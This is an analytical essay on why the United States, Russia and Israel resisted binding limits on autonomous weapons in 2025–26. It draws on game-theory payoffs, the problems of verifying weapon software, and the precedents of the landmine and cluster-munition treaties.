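The export motive is most plausible for Israel, whose arms industry is large relative to its economy and depends heavily on foreign buyers. Its defence ministry reported exports of $14.8 billion for 2024 but does not list autonomous weapons separately, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that trade a treaty would endanger. The amount may be small, because even the ICRC's proposal would let an army use a Harpy against a radar where there are no civilians or civilian objects, if the munition neutralised itself when it found no target.

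Israel has put strategic interests ahead of arms sales before. When China sent Harpy components back to Israel for work in 2004, the United States objected, and the dispute led Israel to tighten its export controls. Israel gave up business with a large customer to keep its alliance with the United States. Exports may well be one reason for Israel's position on autonomous weapons, but its own military need for them would be enough to explain that position.

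### Programmes in 2025 and 2026

All four states were investing in autonomy while the talks went on, although only the United States has published a budget for it.

| State | Development | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command; a Marine Corps demonstration of the Hornet in July 2026 | $13.4 billion requested for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 |
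| Russia | A separate branch of the armed forces for uncrewed systems, formed in 2025 | No separate figure |
| China | New uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and submarines at the military parade of September 2025 | Total defence budget of about 1.78 trillion yuan in 2025, without a figure for autonomy |
| Israel | A defence ministry directorate for AI and autonomy, established in January 2025 | No separate figure |

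The American sum covers much more than autonomous weapons. Most of it was for uncrewed aircraft and ships, many of which carry sensors or cargo, or fire only on an operator's command. The sum therefore does not show what the Pentagon would have given up under a treaty.

President Vladimir Putin gave the strongest political endorsement of autonomy. Interfax's *Russia should dramatically increase use of autonomous systems in all spheres* (2026) quotes him telling a meeting in January that it was wrong to put "barriers, obstacles" in the way of the technology or to avoid decisions "just to be on the safe side". He was speaking about autonomous systems in all areas of life, and the only danger he discussed was outsiders gaining access to the systems or their data. The speech is therefore weak evidence about weapons, but a Russian diplomat who agreed to new prohibitions a few months later would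 have contradicted its general message.

A binding rule would not have stopped any of these programmes in 2026. Under the fastest proposal, the parties would have had a draft protocol late in 2027. It could have entered into force around the middle of 2028 at the earliest, after the twenty acceptances and six-month wait that the Convention requires, and it would have bound only the states that had joined. The protocol on blinding lasers was adopted in 1995 and entered into force in 1998.

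A protocol's effect on later weapons would have depended on its text. The draft rules in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would have limited where the weapons could operate and kept them from changing their own mission. The comparison below assumes a protocol that contained either those rules or the ICRC's stricter proposal.

| Weapon and use | Expert group's draft | ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
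| Small drone that follows a vehicle its operator marked | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ship's gun that fires at missiles | Allowed if the crew can switch it off | Allowed at sea, away from civilians |
| Harpy sent against radars | Allowed within a limited area and time | Allowed only if no civilians or civilian objects are present |
| Munition that searches a busy road for military lorries | Allowed only if people can anticipate and limit its effects | Prohibited |
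| Drone that searches for people | Not prohibited as such | Prohibited |

The moderate version would have left most existing weapons alone and placed conditions on their use. The ICRC's version would have prohibited munitions like the Hornet from searching supply roads for vehicles, a practice that may soon be common. Some Ukrainian strikes may already work this way, if the software chooses the vehicle. A government that wants this ability for its own forces has a military reason to resist the ICRC's version, but a much weaker reason to resist negotiations that might have produced the moderate version. The adopted report was milder than either version. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC told the preparatory committee that a ban on unpredictable weapons had found broad support in the group but was dropped from the final text.

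### Whether cheap autonomy erodes the great powers' lead

Autonomy may instead leave military powers worse off. The United States, Russia and China have spent enormous sums on ships, aircraft and tanks that weaker countries cannot afford. Those countries can buy munitions that cost a few thousand dollars, and self-guidance lets them use these weapons without years of pilot training or a radio network that survives jamming.

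Ukraine has a far smaller economy and air force than Russia, yet it has used cheap drones to strike Russian oil facilities, arms factories and supply lorries. RSIS judged in July 2026 that Ukraine's mid-range drones were having a noticeable effect on the front. Software is also easier to copy than a warship, so any advantage the leading armies gain from autonomy may not last, and armed groups could eventually obtain the software too. On this view, the great powers should want strict limits, because cheap autonomous weapons can defeat their expensive ones.

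There are good objections. The Hornet came from the United States, which suggests that even cheap weapons depend on an advanced industry somewhere. Great powers can also buy cheap munitions, and in larger numbers. They have better satellites to find targets, more chips, and more data to train the software. Ifri (2026), a French research institute's study of the war's technologies, lists autonomous warfare among eight areas from which NATO should learn, and NATO's members can apply those lessons with much larger budgets than Ukraine's. A country fighting for its survival is also unlikely to give up its most useful weapon because of a protocol.

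Russia's behaviour fits these objections better than the theory that it should want limits. It has been attacked with thousands of self-guided munitions and still refused prohibitions. It may expect to gain more from autonomy than it loses, or it may doubt that a rule would restrain Ukraine.

Russia supports binding rules on some other weapons. In the speech in which he rejected new limits on AI weapons, Vorontsov called for a binding treaty against weapons in space, where he accused the United States of seeking dominance. He also called for a binding protocol on biological weapons, with inspections, and accused Western defence ministries of suspicious research in that field. Russia wanted new law in these two fields, where it said its adversaries were the danger, but thought the existing rules were sufficient for autonomous weapons, which it was using every day.

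## Distrust of rivals and the use of the veto

Russia may refuse limits on autonomous weapons partly because it doubts the limits would restrain Ukraine. A state with that doubt may keep such weapons even when it would be safer if neither side had them. It is harder to explain why a state would block a treaty it could decline to join.

Kahn (2021) reports in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* that Robert Trager, a political scientist who attended the Geneva talks in December 2021, thought countries that fear a particular adversary were unlikely to give up autonomous weapons unilaterally. The same fear led Pakistan to become a leading supporter of a binding agreement, though it said it needed the weapons to counter India's unless a ban covered every country.

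### A two-state example

Two rival states can both lose even though each acts sensibly. Suppose each decides whether to deploy autonomous weapons or hold back. The table uses invented numbers for the value of each outcome to one of them.

| | The rival holds back | The rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 3 | 1 |
| The state deploys | 4 | 2 |

Each state scores one point more by deploying, whatever its rival does. Both therefore deploy and score 2, although each would score 3 if both held back. A treaty that contains only promises doesn't change these scores.

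Inspections could change these payoffs. Suppose a state that cheats on a restrained rival has probability p of being caught, and loses c if it is. Cheating is then worth 4 − p × c on average and holding back is worth 3, so holding back is the better choice once p × c exceeds 1. The loss must exceed 2 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and 20 if they catch one in twenty, which is far more than any other payoff in the example.

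The rival usually has to impose that penalty itself. No outside authority can enforce an arms control agreement, so states rely mainly on reciprocity, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out. They may respond to a violation with sanctions, military action or weapons of their own. If the rival only deploys its own weapons, the cheat's gain falls from 4 to 2. With a penalty of 2, inspectors have to catch more than half of all cheats.

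Inspectors who cannot tell a permitted drone from a forbidden one will also accuse innocent states. Suppose they have a probability f of wrongly accusing a state that holds back, and the accusation carries the same penalty c. Holding back is then worth 3 − f × c, and it is the better choice only if (p − f) × c exceeds 1. If inspectors catch 50% of violators and wrongly accuse 40% of the states that hold back, the penalty must exceed 10. If they are guessing, p equals f and no penalty is large enough.

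Even with good inspections, a state still risks being the only one to hold back. If its rival deploys, deploying is worth 2 and holding back is worth 1. Ignoring false accusations, a state that expects its rival to hold back with probability q should hold back only if p × c × q exceeds 1. When p × c is 2, it must think its rival is more likely than not to hold back.

The example also assumes that both states prefer mutual restraint. A government that expects to win an arms race might value mutual deployment at 3.5 and so not want the treaty even with perfect inspections. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argued in 2021 that the great powers should want at least a ban on small autonomous weapons that hunt people, because terrorists could use them for mass murder. He thought the powers would be more reluctant to give up larger systems for attacking ships and tanks. Noel Sharkey, a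 spokesman for Stop Killer Robots, called this a fringe view and said campaigners were just as worried about the larger weapons.

### Checking software

Nuclear inspectors can often measure what they need to know. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they used detectors to distinguish types of missile by their neutron signatures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI. Trained experts can check a physical measurement against an objective standard, but they have no similar method for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens.

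A permitted drone and a forbidden one can differ only in their software, so an inspector would have to examine the software and then be sure that the army would use the same version in battle. The army could install a different version after the inspector left. It would also have a legitimate reason to refuse access, since an enemy who knew how the drone recognised tanks could learn to fool it.

For this reason, most proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on hardware. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that software spreads easily and evades monitoring, and that American efforts have focused on restricting the supply of chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic about verifying agreements on AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips. Baker argues that, with preparation,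 the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those states managed in nuclear arms control. States would need secure and affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and an initial inspection system whose gaps they could close quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also addresses large-scale AI and proposes six layers of checks.

This optimism does not apply to small drones. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a drone's targeting program can run on a single cheap chip of a kind also useful in civilian products.

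Another approach is cryptographic: a computer proves that a particular program produced a particular result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a 2024 experiment in which a proof took 803 seconds for the language model Llama-13B. A drone's image-recognition program is much smaller, so a proof should take less time. But the proof would show only that the declared program had run on that occasion, not that the army had no other program.

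A treaty could instead require armies to record who or what chose each target, and let investigators examine the records after a suspicious strike. The army would still control the records, so this would work best against careless violations. Limits on how long a munition may circle before it attacks would be easier to check than limits on what it may target, because observers can time the circling but cannot see what the munition was programmed to look for.

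States have made treaties with weak verification before, with mixed results. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, and its violations are notorious. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows one party to demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that none has ever taken place.

Russia, the United States and Israel do not appear to have used the difficulty of verification as a main argument against a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2026, although it would be a respectable reason to oppose one. It is therefore mostly an explanation that outsiders can offer for their opposition.

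### What earlier weapons treaties achieved

The Convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, yet *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* counts it among the successes of arms control. The ban was fairly easy to accept because armies kept their other lasers and had many other ways to disable an enemy. If an army used a blinding laser, doctors would probably recognise the injuries. But a strike by an autonomous drone leaves much the same wreckage as a strike by a piloted one.

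Landmines were a harder case because armies had used them for decades. Talks under the Convention produced only modest new limits in 1996, since the states that used mines most would not accept more. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then hosted a conference of 50 states in October 1996 and invited governments to return within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa. Norway later hosted similar negotiations on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and states adopted a treaty in 2008.

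The table combines figures from Global Rift, ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) and JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. Most of the figures first came from the campaigns for the two treaties.

| | Landmine treaty | Cluster-munition treaty |
|---|---|---|
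| Parties in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Stocks that parties destroyed | More than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions and 179 million submunitions |
| Recent use by parties | Ukraine | None confirmed |
| Recent use by other states | Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran | Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Myanmar and Thailand |
| Casualties in 2025 | At least 6,929, including from other explosive remnants of war | At least 1,063 |
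| Withdrawals | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland | Lithuania |

The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions have changed the behavior of members far more than that of non-members. The number of countries with land contaminated by anti-personnel mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. But among non-members, Russia has used mines and cluster munitions widely in Ukraine, and the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024.

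Lithuania left the cluster-munition treaty in March 2025, becoming the first state to withdraw from a global humanitarian treaty, according to the ICRC. Its president's office argued that the treaty limited the country's defence capabilities and weakened deterrence, as Via Baltica's *Lithuania* reported. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. The Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) treated the first withdrawal as a cause of the others and warned of a "domino effect", but fear of Russia would explain all six withdrawals equally well.

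These countries were in the worst position in the two-state example, holding back while a rival deployed. Leaving the Mine Ban Treaty moved them from an outcome worth 1 to one worth 2. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland also planned to produce new mines. The treaty does not let a state withdraw during an armed conflict, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other parties replied that the treaty did not allow this either.

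More than 150 countries stayed in the landmine treaty despite the withdrawals, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined it in the same period. Most of these countries do not border a hostile state that is laying mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably hold in the same places and come under the greatest strain in countries that do border such a state.

### Why block a treaty instead of staying outside it

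The United States did not join the protocol on blinding lasers until 2009. It could also stay outside a protocol on autonomous weapons, as could Russia and Israel. Blocking such a protocol makes more sense if it would disadvantage them even if they didn't join.

A treaty can stigmatize a weapon even for states that never join. The United States never joined the landmine treaty but obeyed much of it for years. Abramson writes that it used anti-personnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, produced no new ones, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. When Trump lifted Obama's geographic limit on their use in 2020, the White House said the limit could put American forces at "a severe disadvantage" against their adversaries. The complaint was about Obama's policy rather than the treaty, but that policy had brought the United States closer to the treaty's terms. An official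 who remembered this might well prefer no treaty on autonomous weapons at all.

The stigma against mines has limits, however. In December 2025 Hegseth issued a memo for the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, that removed all geographic limits on mines and let regional commanders authorise their use. He called mines a "force multiplier" that needs fewer soldiers and less ammunition.

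A treaty can also put pressure on suppliers and allies. Kahn reports that many arms makers stopped producing landmines after the ban. Makers of autonomous weapons would feel less pressure, because many of their components are ordinary cameras, chips and software. But the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed that a supplier may refuse even without a treaty, and a treaty would give other suppliers a legal standard to cite. Allies that joined might have to stop hosting or helping American forces that used forbidden weapons. Negotiators can avoid this problem by letting members take part in joint operations with states outside the treaty, as the cluster-munition treaty does.

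The third possible drawback is legal. Customary international law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it, and it can bind states that never signed a treaty on the subject. Even without a veto, a state can usually escape a new customary rule by objecting persistently while the rule is forming. But a protocol that the Convention's parties adopted by consensus would be better evidence of a general rule than a treaty that the United States and Russia opposed from the start.

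Governments have said little in public about stigma, pressure on allies or suppliers, or the growth of customary law, apart from India's request in September not to stigmatise new technologies. In the reports from November, none of the three main opponents gave any of these as a reason for its opposition.

The three governments' conduct best supports the third motive. The United States, Russia and Israel all argued in the expert group that certain words did not state existing legal rules. 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, says that the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to the closed final session, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The Post cited documents it had seen and three people with knowledge of the talks. Governments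 would be unlikely to send so many lawyers to work on a non-binding report unless they expected others to cite it later.

The East Asia Institute, a South Korean research organisation, attributed the result in September to the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight of AI and to Russia's distrust of rules led by Western countries, according to the same summary. Other analysts thought that both governments wanted to keep control of the rules. These explanations are plausible, but neither government has confirmed them.

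Weak talks may also serve opponents of a treaty better than no talks. After the 2021 Review Conference, the American representative called its vague result "a dream mandate" for all countries, because it ruled nothing out. Such a mandate gives the treaty's supporters a reason to stay in a forum where their opponents have a veto. Løvold thinks Russia and the United States got what they wanted in November for much the same reason. This would explain why they weakened the mandate but did not block it. If the talks had collapsed, supporters might have left at once and written a stricter treaty without either country.

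### A treaty without the main producers

Supporters of binding rules have enough states to negotiate elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states midway through the conference, and the broader count of 130 in October exceeded the number that signed the landmine ban in 1997. A government could host the negotiations, as Canada and Norway did. Supporters could also use the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. Klare notes that opponents of nuclear weapons secured their 2017 ban that way.

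A host would need conviction and money, since Sharkey estimated in 2021 that the negotiations might cost one country millions of dollars. Campaigners hoped at the time that New Zealand, Norway, Germany or the Netherlands would host. New Zealand remains an obvious candidate because it was also one of the seven countries that proposed a one-year negotiation in 2026, though it does not appear to have offered. A separate treaty could cover the use of autonomous weapons by police, which the Convention does not, and could include the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants.

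Trager doubted that the landmine precedent would work for autonomous weapons. He said that governments that gave up mines and cluster munitions knew what those weapons could do, whereas armies had hardly used autonomous weapons in 2021. Several years of war in Ukraine have weakened that objection, but they have also made autonomous weapons more attractive. The five countries that have just left the landmine treaty are unlikely to accept strict limits on drones while Russia refuses to. France and Germany might also hesitate, since they backed a much looser mandate in November.

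Stigma would probably be weaker too. Photographs of people maimed by mines helped win support for the landmine ban, and anyone who found a mine knew what it was. The victim of a drone strike usually cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Campaigners would therefore struggle to shame a government that denied using a forbidden weapon.

A treaty among willing states would still restrain its members, and it could set a standard for others to adopt later. At first, it would do little to limit the weapons that Russia, the United States, Israel and China build for themselves. In the two-state example, it would help the rivals only if both joined.

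Supporters can eventually take both routes, as they did with landmines. In May 1996 the Convention's parties tightened the existing protocol on mines, and nineteen months later many of the same states signed the full ban. The United States accepted only the protocol, which it still follows. Hegseth's memo cites the protocol as a legal obligation and says that American forces will scatter anti-personnel mines from a distance only if the mines destroy and deactivate themselves. The protocol, though modest, outlasted stricter national policies that were not legally binding. A mild protocol on autonomous weapons could likewise be worth having, even if other states later agreed on a stronger treaty.

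Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, expects the choice between staying in the current talks and starting a separate process to depend on the sessions in 2027 and 2028. Speaking in a personal capacity to Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, he said a separate process would also require the pro-treaty majority to have the political will to change forums. Waiting until 2028 gives armies two more years to buy weapons they will be reluctant to give up. Leaving now would end the best chance of binding the United States and Russia to anything. Supporters could stay while preparing a separate negotiation. This would give both governments a reason to compromise, since they could not veto a treaty written elsewhere.
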